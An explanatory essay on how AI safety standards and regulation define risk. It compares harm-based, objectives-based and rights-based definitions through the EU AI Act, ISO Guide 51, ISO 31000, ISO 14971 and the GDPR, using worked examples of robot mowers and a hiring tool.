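# How AI Safety Standards and Regulation Define Risk

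## What a definition of risk decides

Most rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are duties to manage risk. The European Union's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. International standards bodies publish guidance on AI risk management, and the companies that build the most capable models publish their own policies on severe risks. But "risk" does not mean the same thing in all of these documents, so an organisation can follow one carefully without considering a danger that is the top priority in another.

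Three definitions account for most of the difference. Under the harm-based definition, from safety engineering, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the objectives-based definition, from organisational management, risk is the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives. Under the rights-based definition, from human rights and data protection law, risk is a possible interference with people's legal rights, judged by how serious the interference is and whether it is justified.

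The harm-based wording appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. The objectives-based wording is from ISO 31000, the 2018 risk management guidelines, and the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces it in its *Risk* entry. The rights-based definition has no official wording. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) point out in *What could possibly go wrong?* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies throughout on "risk to the rights and freedoms" of people but never specifically defines it.

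Suppose a company that looks after public parks buys a fleet of robot mowers that steer by camera. A safety engineer wants to know how likely a blade is to cut someone and how bad the wound would be. The finance director has targets for the year, and counts as risk both the chance that the mowers break down and the chance that they work so well that the company wins new contracts. A privacy lawyer notices that the cameras film everyone who sits on the grass. The filming may interfere with a right even if it causes no injury or financial loss, and the company needs a good enough reason for it. Each of the three could write a complete risk assessment that leaves out what concerns the other two.

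### Basic vocabulary

Most of the technical terms come from safety engineering. In Guide 51, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the mower's blade. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, uses the same terms and notes that they are broad enough to cover substances, processes and premises as well as products.

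A mower blade locked in a shed is a hazard, but it poses no risk while nobody can reach it. Guide 51 makes the probability of harm depend on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. In an invented example, somebody is within reach of the mower during one working hour in a hundred, the mower fails to stop in one of every ten thousand such hours, and half the people in its path do not get out of the way. The probability of an injury is then 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one in two million for each hour of mowing. Severity is a separate quantity that describes how bad the harm is if it occurs. The same failure might damage one person's shoe and sever another person's foot.

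Engineers can work on any of these factors. Guide 51 recommends changing the design first, then adding guards and protective devices, and relying on instructions to the user last. Guards can fail and users may ignore instructions, but a blade too small to cut deeply stays that way. The risk left after these measures is called residual risk. Because some always remains, the guide discourages the word "safe" and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", since readers tend to take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

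A threshold is a level at which a rule starts to require something different, such as stronger safeguards, a senior manager's approval or a halt. The obvious choice is to set it on the risk itself, for example at no more than one serious injury in ten million mowing hours, but a rule can also set it on severity alone or on a property of the hazard, such as blade speed. AI developers mostly do something like the last of these, using capability thresholds that depend on what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring capabilities, which they class as sources of risk rather than risks. On their account, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and the estimate itself would have to be in units of likelihood and harm.

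### Five questions behind any definition

In *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies written for the US National Research Council, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued that the choice of definition can change the outcome of policy debates, how money is divided among safety measures and the distribution of political power. Paul Slovic, another psychologist of risk, was blunter in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999): "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power." Slovic also held that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. Whether or not he is right about that, people who agree on every fact may rank the same options differently because they are counting different things. What they count depends on how their definition settles five questions.

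Whether a risk has risen or fallen can depend on how it is measured. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, borrow an example from coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, mines became much less dangerous in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous in accidental deaths per employee. Both figures are correct, because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner, and each miner was producing more coal. If each miner digs three times as much coal while the chance of dying rises by a tenth, deaths per ton fall by almost two thirds. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will prefer to measure deaths per ton, while a union leader will prefer deaths per employee.

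The same split appears in AI rules. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the AI Act have to address risks to individuals. The two can overlap. The park company may well count visitor safety among its objectives, and then an injured visitor is a loss under the objectives-based definition too, but only because the company chose that objective.

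A definition of risk decides which losses count. Guide 51 covers harm to people's bodies, property and the environment. The GDPR's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) adds non-physical harms, including discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's personal data. The AI Act uses the harm-based formula, but none of the sixty-eight definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "harm".

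As Fischhoff noted, a definition of risk that counts only one kind of harm favours technologies that do many kinds of damage over those that do a lot of one kind. Even counting only deaths leaves a choice of measure, because lost life expectancy gives more weight to a child's death than a simple death count does. Fischhoff's hardest case is worry. People who live near a dangerous plant lose sleep and time over it even if it never fails, and the total effect could be intolerably large yet too diffuse to detect.

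**Do gains count?** ISO 31000 counts gains as risk, since an effect of uncertainty "can be positive, negative or both". The finance director's lucky contracts are therefore upside risk. The harm-based definition excludes gains from the risk itself, but they matter when someone decides how much risk to tolerate. Most people tolerate a mower's residual risk only because the mower cuts grass. In rights law, the gain is part of the justification, because the company has to show that it films people for a legitimate purpose and that the filming is necessary for that purpose. All three approaches consider benefits, but they differ in whether a benefit can cancel a loss inside a single figure and whether the people who gain must be the people who bear the loss.

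**How does likelihood enter?** The harm-based definition calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. The most common method is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of one death and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a hundred deaths then both come to 0.01 expected deaths, so anyone who thinks the second is worse needs a different formula. Fischhoff objected that averages treat a technology with a steady yearly toll like one that is harmless except for a rare catastrophe. ISO 31000 leaves likelihood out of its definition and mentions it in a note on how people usually express risk.

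Likelihood fits less easily into rights law. In the GDPR's preamble, *Recital 76 Risk Assessment* (gdpr-info.eu) calls for an objective assessment of likelihood and severity. But the mower's cameras are certain to film people, so the open question is whether the filming is acceptable. Kloza and colleagues describe how a data protection impact assessment therefore combines a risk assessment with a test of necessity and proportionality.

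**Who decides what is acceptable?** Guide 51 bases acceptable risk on "the current values of society", what is achievable and what is cost-effective. Drafting committees or manufacturers then turn these into risk acceptability criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether a residual risk is acceptable. Under the objectives-based definition, the organisation sets its own criteria, which is reasonable when the objectives are its own but less so when outsiders bear the loss. When risk is defined in terms of rights, an organisation may make the first assessment, but regulators and courts can overrule it.

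### The documents and their legal force

Only some of these documents are legally binding, and their definitions of risk matter more. An EU regulation has the most legal force. The European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt it, usually after a Commission proposal, and it applies directly as law across the EU.

The AI Act is a regulation that bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Providers may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and most are subject to few duties or none. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,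 gives spam filters and computer games as examples of this last group. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. Duties under that chapter depend more on a model's capabilities than on any one use, and models that pose "systemic risk" are subject to extra duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

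The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards translate them into technical detail. The Commission requests these standards, and the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them through committees of experts from industry, research and civil society. A joint CEN and CENELEC committee, JTC 21, writes the standards for AI. Commission representatives attend its meetings but do not draft. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

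Once a standard is cited, a provider who follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption covers a legal requirement only to the extent that the standard does, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to show that they comply. By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published one such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

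A code of practice is weaker than a harmonised standard because it brings no presumption of conformity. Independent experts drafted one for general-purpose models in a process the Commission organised, and the Commission endorsed it. Companies sign voluntarily and can use it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models by October 2026, so the code is the main practical guide to that part of the law.

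International standards come from federations of national standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. ISO (2019) describes its standards as voluntary, but they gain force when a customer writes one into a contract or a legislator refers to one in legislation.

Many of these standards are for management systems. They set out how an organisation should arrange its policies, responsibilities and internal checks, not how a particular product should behave. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates those that contain requirements from those that contain only guidance. An outside auditor can certify a company only against requirements, so a company can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, but not for ISO 31000, which is guidance. An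 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission has asked for a separate European standard.

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes and publishes for handling severe risks from its most capable models. The developer chooses the thresholds and can revise them. A framework is not legally binding unless a law makes it so. California passed such a law in 2025, requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

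## Harm to people or effect on objectives, 1981 to 2018

Engineers developed the harm-based definition for machines that could kill people, especially nuclear reactors. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which graphed how often accidents might kill ten, a hundred or a thousand people. Critics objected that the graphs were uncertain and that no list of possible accidents could be complete. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), by two American engineering consultants, addressed both objections by defining risk so that an analyst could state how uncertain the figures were and allow for accidents nobody had thought of.

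### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick began by distinguishing risk from uncertainty, arguing that risk requires both uncertainty and possible damage. An heir who does not yet know whether an estate is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but hardly at risk, because neither outcome is a loss.

A risk analysis then has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible accident gets a row in a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x it would cause. The risk is the whole table, or in their notation the set of triplets R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where i runs from 1 to the number of scenarios.

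In an invented season, the parks company faces a 1-in-100 chance that a robot mower's blade injures one person, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a runaway mower injures five, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that a faulty software update injures a hundred. Adding these chances, starting with the worst accident, gives a 0.0001 chance of at least a hundred injuries, a 0.0011 chance of at least five, and a 0.0111 chance of at least one. A graph of these totals against the number of injuries is called a risk curve.

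The method in TU Delft's teaching text *Definition of Risk* multiplies each probability by its consequence and adds the results. For this table, that gives 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.01, or 0.025 expected injuries a season. But a fleet with a 1-in-40 chance of injuring one person, and no chance of doing anything worse, also comes to 0.025. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick found "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". They also allowed damage to have several dimensions, so injuries and broken fences can stay in separate columns without being converted into a common unit.

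To show how sure an analyst is of a risk curve, Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which is how often something would happen over many trials, from probability, which is how confident someone is. An analyst who does not know how often mowers run away can assign probabilities to the possible frequencies. The single curve then becomes a family of curves, and the analyst might report 90% confidence that five or more injuries will happen in no more than one season in five hundred. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven (2010) explains that the triplet's probabilities are degrees of belief in a unique situation, whereas in a repeatable one they are frequencies that nobody knows exactly. If a standard uses the word "probability" without defining it, readers have to choose between these meanings.

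For accidents nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick added a last row called "other". An analyst can estimate its probability by treating the absence of such accidents so far as evidence and applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information. The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If such accidents happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of a hundred years without one is about 0.00005 when the true rate is one every ten years, and about 0.90 when it is one every thousand years. A clean record of that length is therefore strong evidence against frequent accidents but very weak evidence against rare ones. A new product has no record, so the figure in the last row is mostly the analyst's prior opinion.

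None of this determines whether a risk is acceptable, and Kaplan and Garrick thought people usually framed that question badly. They argued that no risk is acceptable on its own, since a rational person takes one only for the benefits that come with it, and not even then if the same benefits are available with less risk. In their view, a decision-maker should compare whole options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks, and pick the best mix. Benefits are therefore central to the decision, but the table of triplets doesn't include them.

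The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) describes the triplet as a working definition used particularly by the nuclear industry and its US regulator. The engineer and risk analyst Paté-Cornell still limits risk to bad outcomes, describing it as uncertain scenarios in which the outcome may be negative.

### From hazard to harm

A committee writing a safety standard for lawnmowers rarely has the data for a family of curves. ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives such committees a simpler version of the idea, in which a chain leads from a hazard, such as the blade, to harm. A hazardous situation arises when someone comes within reach of the blade. A hazardous event is whatever can then turn that exposure into harm, such as the mower's camera failing to recognise a child in green clothes. Most hazardous situations pass without a hazardous event, and some hazardous events cause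 no harm, for instance because the child jumps clear.

Users of the guide work through the chain for one hazard at a time. They identify who is likely to use the product, including people who may not understand the danger, and how they will use it. They look for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, estimate the risk from each, and reduce it until it is tolerable. A drafting committee can do this itself for hazards it knows about, or write a standard that leaves the work to manufacturers.

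Use includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. If children are likely to try to ride on a robot mower, the manufacturer has to plan for it, even if the manual forbids it. This widens the assessment considerably but adds no new kinds of harm. An applicant who loses a job offer because of a faulty program has not suffered harm as the guide defines it unless their health also suffers.

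The guide treats "tolerable" risk as the same thing as acceptable risk and sets no number for it. It calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. The risk from a mower that cannot detect a hand may be tolerable while the sensors cost more than the mower, but no longer tolerable once they cost a few euros. Suitability for purpose can also affect the level, so a product's usefulness can influence how much risk people accept, but not the estimate of that risk.

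The first edition of the guide (ISO/IEC, 1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition has nearly the same wording. Under this definition, a product is safe if its remaining risk is low enough for society to accept.

Manufacturers must reduce risk through design first, then guards, then instructions. Guards are for hazards that a design change cannot reasonably remove or sufficiently reduce. Instructions may never replace a design measure or guard that the manufacturer could have used. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify a blade that could have been smaller by putting a sticker on the mower telling parents to keep children away. Drafters must also check that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk, as a steel guard might if it made the mower heavy enough to crush a foot.

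### Where benefits enter for medical devices

ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk in the same way as Guide 51, counting only harm. Medical devices are a hard case for this definition because many injure people in order to help them. Under the standard, the manufacturer sets acceptability criteria in a plan, estimates each risk, compares it with the criteria, and adds protective measures where the risk is too high.

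Under ISO 14971, the estimated risk of a medical device doesn't depend on its benefit. If one in fifty patients with an implanted pump for heart failure gets a serious infection where the cable passes through the skin, that estimate is the same whether the pump adds ten years or ten days to a patient's life. The manufacturer may ask whether the benefit outweighs this particular risk only if the risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and no practicable change would lower it. Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* quotes draft guidance under which the comparison needs objective evidence and should leave out purely theoretical benefits.

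According to the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021), the manufacturer of any device must also weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use, even if each individual risk is acceptable. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that this is necessary because several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly large one. For example, if one protective measure controls two separate risks, its failure would leave both uncontrolled. A procedure that assesses hazards one at a time can easily miss this combined risk.

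The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 added a definition of "benefit", which begins with a "positive impact or desirable outcome" of using the device, as quoted by the training and consulting firm Johner Institute. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, benefits may come from clinical outcomes, the patient's quality of life, diagnosis or public health. The list does not include the manufacturer's profit. Manufacturers applying the standard therefore weigh harm to health against gains in health, often for the same patient.

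European law is stricter than the international standard. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, a consultancy's guide to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, points out that the standard lets a manufacturer ignore negligible risks. The regulation requires the manufacturer to reduce every risk as far as possible and to weigh all risks against the benefits. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a large benefit to justify a small risk that it could have removed. Kaplan and Garrick thought a rational person would insist on something close to this.

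### How risk came to include gains

Business managers, by contrast, had to weigh possible gains as well as losses. A British exporter due a million euros in three months, for example, could gain or lose as the exchange rate moves. A contract that fixes the rate today would remove both possibilities, so an analysis that lists only losses would make the contract look better than it is.

ISO/IEC's *Risk management* (2002), known as Guide 73, was a vocabulary for people who write standards. Its introduction uses currency movements to explain why risk management had come to cover gains. It defined risk as the "combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". This is close to the safety definition, but it replaces "harm" with "consequence", which could be positive or negative. The guide's notes limit this change. One says that people generally use the word "risk" only when something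 bad is at least possible, so the heir to the uncertain fortune was still not at risk. Another says that consequences are always negative in matters of safety, where Guide 51 continued to apply.

The bigger change came from Australia and New Zealand, whose joint risk management standard dated from 1995. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009) recounts how their committee decided to promote an international standard instead of revising its own for 2009. ISO set up a working group in 2005, used the 2004 edition of the joint standard as its first draft, and published the result as ISO 31000 in 2009. ISO 31000 kept the step-by-step process for managing risk unchanged but redefined risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A new edition of Guide 73 appeared the same year, and the text that InterPARES Trust reproduces has the same definition.

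Probability and events moved from the definition into the notes, and the note about bad outcomes was removed. Under this wording, the heir's possible second million can count as risk if it affects one of the heir's objectives. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), keeps this definition. Its note on effects describes an effect as a deviation from the expected and allows for positive ones.

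Managers had good reasons to want a definition tied to objectives. At the launch, FMLink's *New ISO standard guides effective risk management* (2009) quoted Kevin Knight, who chaired the working group, as saying that organisations of every size face uncertainty. A company has to decide about products, loans, staff and safety, and this definition lets it use one procedure for all of them. The broader definition also guards against excessive caution, because a manager whose only task is to reduce possible losses can do so by never trying anything. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's text tells organisations to identify the risks of not pursuing an opportunity, and it lists taking more risk to pursue an opportunity as a way of treating risk, an option that Guide 51 does not include.

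The 2018 edition focuses more on the organisation. It covers "managing risk faced by organizations" and gives the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value. ISO 31073, the vocabulary that replaced Guide 73 in 2022, keeps the definition. ISO's *Risk management* entry for ISO 31073 also limits the scope to risks that organisations face, and shows that a proposal to revise the standard ended in March 2025.

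### A hiring tool counted three ways

Suppose a firm buys a program that ranks job applicants. The program has a 10% chance of wrongly screening out qualified people, costing them 100 units of money in lost earnings, and a 60% chance of working well enough to save the firm 50 units in recruitment costs. Guide 51 would not count lost earnings as harm, but this example does, so that the two definitions differ only in how they treat gains and the question of who bears the loss.

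The usual multiplication gives a harm-based risk of 0.10 × 100, or 10 units. The risk would still be 10 units if the firm stood to save 5,000 units instead of 50.

The firm could instead use the objectives-based definition and combine gains and losses in one figure, which is called netting. The expected gain is 0.60 × 50, or 30. If fair treatment of applicants is one of the firm's objectives, it may count their loss in full, and the result is 30 − 10 = +20. But it may count only its own losses. If it would bear 5 of the 100 units, in complaints and legal fees, the expected loss falls to 0.10 × 5, or 0.5, and the result rises to +29.5, although the applicants are no better off.

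The firm's next step depends on which figure it uses. Suppose it could pay 2 units to have a person review the rejected applications, which would cut the chance of wrongful screening from 10% to 5%.

| Method | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based: applicants' expected loss | 10 | 5 |
| Netted, with the applicants' loss in full | +20 | +23 |
| Netted, with only the firm's share of the loss | +29.5 | +27.75 |

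The review improves the result by 3 for a firm that counts the whole loss, so that firm pays for it. A firm that counts only its own share of the loss does not, because the review costs 2 and saves it 0.25. That firm would consider the tool worthwhile even if harm to applicants were certain, since 30 − 5 leaves 25, whereas a firm that counts the whole loss would give up the tool once the chance of harm passed 30%.

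In this example, leaving out other people's losses distorts the result more than netting does, although netting gets most of the criticism. A firm that nets honestly can still see when the harm grows. If it counts only its own share, it would put the loss at 0.5 even without netting. The law can narrow the gap between the firm's share and the whole loss. If a court would make the firm pay the applicants all 100 units, the two are equal and the figure drops back to +20.

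ISO 31000 permits netting but does not require it. Its definition of risk has no rule for combining effects, and the standard as a whole is guidance. The 2009 text, in the version published by Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand, says that an analyst may need separate figures for different groups, and that decisions should consider how much risk is tolerable for outsiders who bear it while the organisation benefits. It adds that a severe but rare risk can warrant treatment that is not justifiable on economic grounds. A firm that reported only +29.5 could still quote the definition correctly, but it would be ignoring this advice.

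### The dispute over the wording

Grant Purdy, an Australian consultant who had worked on the new definition, made the case for it in *ISO 31000:2009* (Purdy, 2010). He argued that the standard offered a simple way of thinking about risk and would start to resolve the inconsistent definitions used across fields. The standard had taken four years and seven drafts, with input from hundreds of risk professionals. This is decent evidence that practitioners found the wording acceptable, but weaker evidence that they understood it in the same way, because committee members can agree on a phrase that each of them reads differently.

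The common language for risk is only partly in place, since ISO still has one definition for safety and another for the management of organisations. AI standards are divided in the same way. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 follow the management approach, and a draft European standard, prEN 18228, follows the safety one. Purdy conceded that the change would be difficult for people with their own specialised language, and called compromise an inevitable consequence of standardisation. Safety engineers kept the word "harm", which the compromise would have required them to give up.

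Matthew Leitch, a British consultant, argued in the same journal in the same year that ISO 31000 was unclear, was impossible to comply with, would lead to illogical decisions and had too little to do with mathematics. The complaint about compliance is fair but minor. An annex to the 2009 edition describes an ideal organisation that explicitly considers risk in every decision, however unimportant, which no organisation does. But the standard is not meant for certification, so no organisation would fail a certification audit for falling short of this ideal.

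The charge of illogical decisions is stronger. Under ISO 31000, an organisation compares each risk with criteria it set at the start, and only then considers what it could do about the risk. It might therefore leave an "acceptable" risk alone even when a cheap remedy is available. Kaplan and Garrick had warned against judging risks in isolation for much the same reason. But the process in Guide 51 also stops once a risk is tolerable, so this is an argument against fixed criteria in general and gives no reason to prefer the harm-based definition.

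In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk curves. Under the ISO wording, two analysts with the same evidence can properly reach different answers because their organisations have different objectives. A company's board may want risk assessed against its own objectives, but a regulator that has to compare two companies' products cannot use the results unless it also sets the same objectives for both.

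Aven (2011) argued that Guide 73 failed to give consistent and meaningful definitions of many key concepts, with risk as the main example. The note's definition of an effect as a deviation from the expected supports this criticism. If a factory expects three serious injuries a year and has exactly three, there has been no effect, and so on a literal reading there was no risk. The harm-based definition would count all three injuries. Under the note, the effect is measured against what the factory expected. It would also be sensible to measure it against the factory's objective, and if that objective was zero injuries, three would be a deviation. The 2009 edition did at least explain "uncertainty" as a lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood, but the 2018 edition dropped that explanation.

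*What is risk?*, a blog review of a framework Aven helped develop, describes risk as the impact of events relative to some reference, together with the uncertainty about them. The impact can be positive or negative, so Aven was not trying to limit risk to harm. The consultancy Risk Doctor (2020) also accepts positive risks, but prefers to define risk as "an uncertainty that, if it occurs, will have an effect on objectives". It considers dealing with the uncertainty more proactive than dealing with the effect. This objection seems weak in practice, because the options for treating risk in ISO 31000 already include removing its source and changing its likelihood. Risk Doctor also doubted that established practice would change to match the new wording. Practice in safety engineering has not changed, though ISO's own management standards have moved a long way toward the new wording.

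Other critics object to counting gains as risk. Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 and the triplet for advanced AI, partly because many experts reject upside risk, and partly because ISO 31000 is mainly about risk to the organisation, while AI can also harm society. Their second reason is stronger. Counting gains is fairly harmless when the same party stands to gain and to lose, as the exporter does. The heart patient is in a similar position and can refuse the pump. But an applicant rejected by the hiring tool gets none of the firm's savings and had no say in the purchase. A manager can also take a gain seriously without calling it a risk, since Kaplan and Garrick's decision-maker considers benefits too, in a separate column.

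Some management standards have begun to separate risk from opportunity again. The certification company DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* lists separate clauses for risk and opportunity among the changes in the 2026 edition of ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard. ISO/IEC began a periodic review of Guide 51 in October 2024. ISO's *Risk management* project page shows a committee draft for a third edition of ISO 31000, and ISO closed the comment period on 1 March 2026.

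ISO is also preparing a guideline, ISO 31011, which bears on whose losses count. ISO's *Management System to address risks and opportunities* distinguishes between risks that organisations face, risks that they cause through their products and services, and risks to society as a whole. In the hiring example, the firm's 5 units are a risk it faces, and the applicants' 95 are a risk it causes.

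## Risk to rights, from data protection to impact assessments, 2016 to 2025

The applicants whom the hiring tool rejects have legal rights that do not depend on the firm's objectives or on its share of the loss. EU law entitles them to fair handling of their personal data and protects them from discrimination. Lawyers traditionally asked whether the firm had respected such a right or violated it. The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, also describes risks to rights in terms of likelihood and severity, and legal scholars still disagree about what a "risk to a right" is.

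### How risk entered data protection law

The EU's 1995 data protection directive set a general duty to notify a regulator about any processing of personal data, which covers almost everything from collecting the data to deleting it. According to the GDPR's preamble, lawmakers dropped this duty because it took time and money without always improving protection. They decided to concentrate on processing likely to create a high risk. The European scholars Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk trace the new approach to the European Commission's 2012 proposal, which required an impact assessment where processing presented "specific risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects", meaning the people the data describe.

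Risk therefore began as a way to decide where to focus effort. A bakery's customers have the same rights over their data as a hospital's patients, but the hospital has more to check. In 2014, the EU's data protection regulators jointly complained that people were presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights. Their statement, quoted in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025), described it as "a scalable and proportionate approach to compliance".

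The GDPR explains the idea in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which guide interpretation but are not binding. Recital 75 connects risk with processing that could cause "physical, material or non-material damage", but its examples are of different kinds. Identity theft is damage that may or may not happen. Depriving people of control over their data is the loss of a right. Processing children's data is an activity that is certain to take place if the organisation goes ahead. Malgieri and Santos call the list confused but welcome the confusion, because it lets courts look beyond damage. Recital 94 supports this broader reading, since it mentions "damage or interference with the rights and freedoms" as separate possible results.

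Recital 76 of the GDPR bases the assessment of likelihood and severity on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. It gives no scale and no numerical threshold between a risk and a high risk.

### The Article 35 assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk. An assessment is always required for automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. The hiring tool probably counts as automated evaluation, and a big enough fleet of camera-steered mowers probably counts as monitoring of public places.

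The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks. The organisation must also seek the views of the people affected, where appropriate.

Necessity and risk are separate items, and a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other. Suppose the parks company keeps every mower recording for a year on a very secure server. The chance of a leak may be tiny, but the storage is still unnecessary for steering, because a mower needs its pictures only at the moment it steers.

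If a high risk remains that the company cannot reduce with available technology at reasonable cost, it must consult the regulator before it starts. Guide 51 treats cost in much the same way. If the processing would break the law, for instance because the company has done too little to identify or reduce the risk, the regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing. A regulator that misses the deadline can still intervene later. The GDPR sets no tolerable level of risk for the regulator to apply.

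### How a court judges an interference

The ideas of necessity and proportionality come from constitutional law. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets the conditions under which public authorities may limit a right. Suppose a town council orders the parks company to keep all mower recordings for six months so that the police can search them for vandals. A resident who often sits in the park then goes to court.

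The court first asks whether the council has interfered with a right. Storing pictures of an identifiable person interferes with that person's private life, even if nobody looks at the pictures. The EU's Court of Justice took this view in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), when it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages. The Court held that it did not matter whether the storage had inconvenienced anyone.

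The council then has to justify what it did. It needs a legal basis, which means a law clear enough for residents to know when the council may keep recordings of them. It also needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. The measure must be necessary for that aim, which means that it helps and that nothing less intrusive would work as well. If the vandals come at night, when the mowers are in their shed, the recordings do not help. If one fixed camera beside the damaged statue would catch them, filming the whole park is unnecessary.

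A measure that passes these tests can still be disproportionate, because a more serious interference needs a more important aim to justify it. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice held that only the fight against serious crime could justify storing everyone's traffic and location data. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the Spanish police wanted only the names and addresses of people who had used SIM cards in a stolen phone. The Court considered this a lesser interference, which fighting ordinary crime could justify. Commercial interests weigh less, and in *Google Spain* (2014) the Court ruled that a search engine's economic interest could not by itself justify a potentially serious interference with privacy. On this reasoning, keeping six months of recordings of every visitor would probably be disproportionate in a case of graffiti.

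Each right also has a core, which lawyers call its essence, and no aim can justify violating that core. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found the core of the right to privacy intact because the stored records did not include the content of messages, but it found the law disproportionate.

Probability is secondary here because the act before the judge has already happened or is certain to happen. A judge may still consider how likely the recordings are to identify a vandal, which affects necessity, or how likely officials are to abuse them, which affects what safeguards are needed.

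### Can anyone weigh a right like a quantity of harm?

In *A risk to a right?*, Gellert and his two co-authors warned that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. A reduction in harm in one place can offset an increase in another, so a factory that causes five more injuries in one workshop and prevents ten in another has reduced its total. But a council that unlawfully opens one resident's letters cannot make up for it by protecting the post of a thousand others. Malgieri and Santos describe a similar view in the work of the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who see rights as moral boundaries that protect human dignity, not as objects that people own in larger or smaller amounts. On this view, crossing a boundary without justification is wrong even if nobody can find any damage.

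This objection is convincing against the kind of netting that made the hiring tool look worthwhile. A tool that rejects women because they are women is unlawful even if it saves the firm money. The objection is less convincing against weighing in general, because judges applying the proportionality test weigh rights against public aims, exempting only the core of each right.

Some scholars have tried to keep the word "risk" while avoiding the trade. Gellert proposed that a risk to a right is the risk of breaking the GDPR's principles. Yeung and Bygrave, as Malgieri and Santos interpret them, treat a risk to a right as uncertainty about whether a situation counts as a violation, so probability applies to a legal judgment rather than an accident. Neither definition can rank violations by itself. A company may be 99% likely to answer one customer's data request a day late and 20% likely to publish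 its patients' medical files. The late reply is more likely, but a sensible regulator would worry more about the files. An assessor therefore also needs a measure of seriousness.

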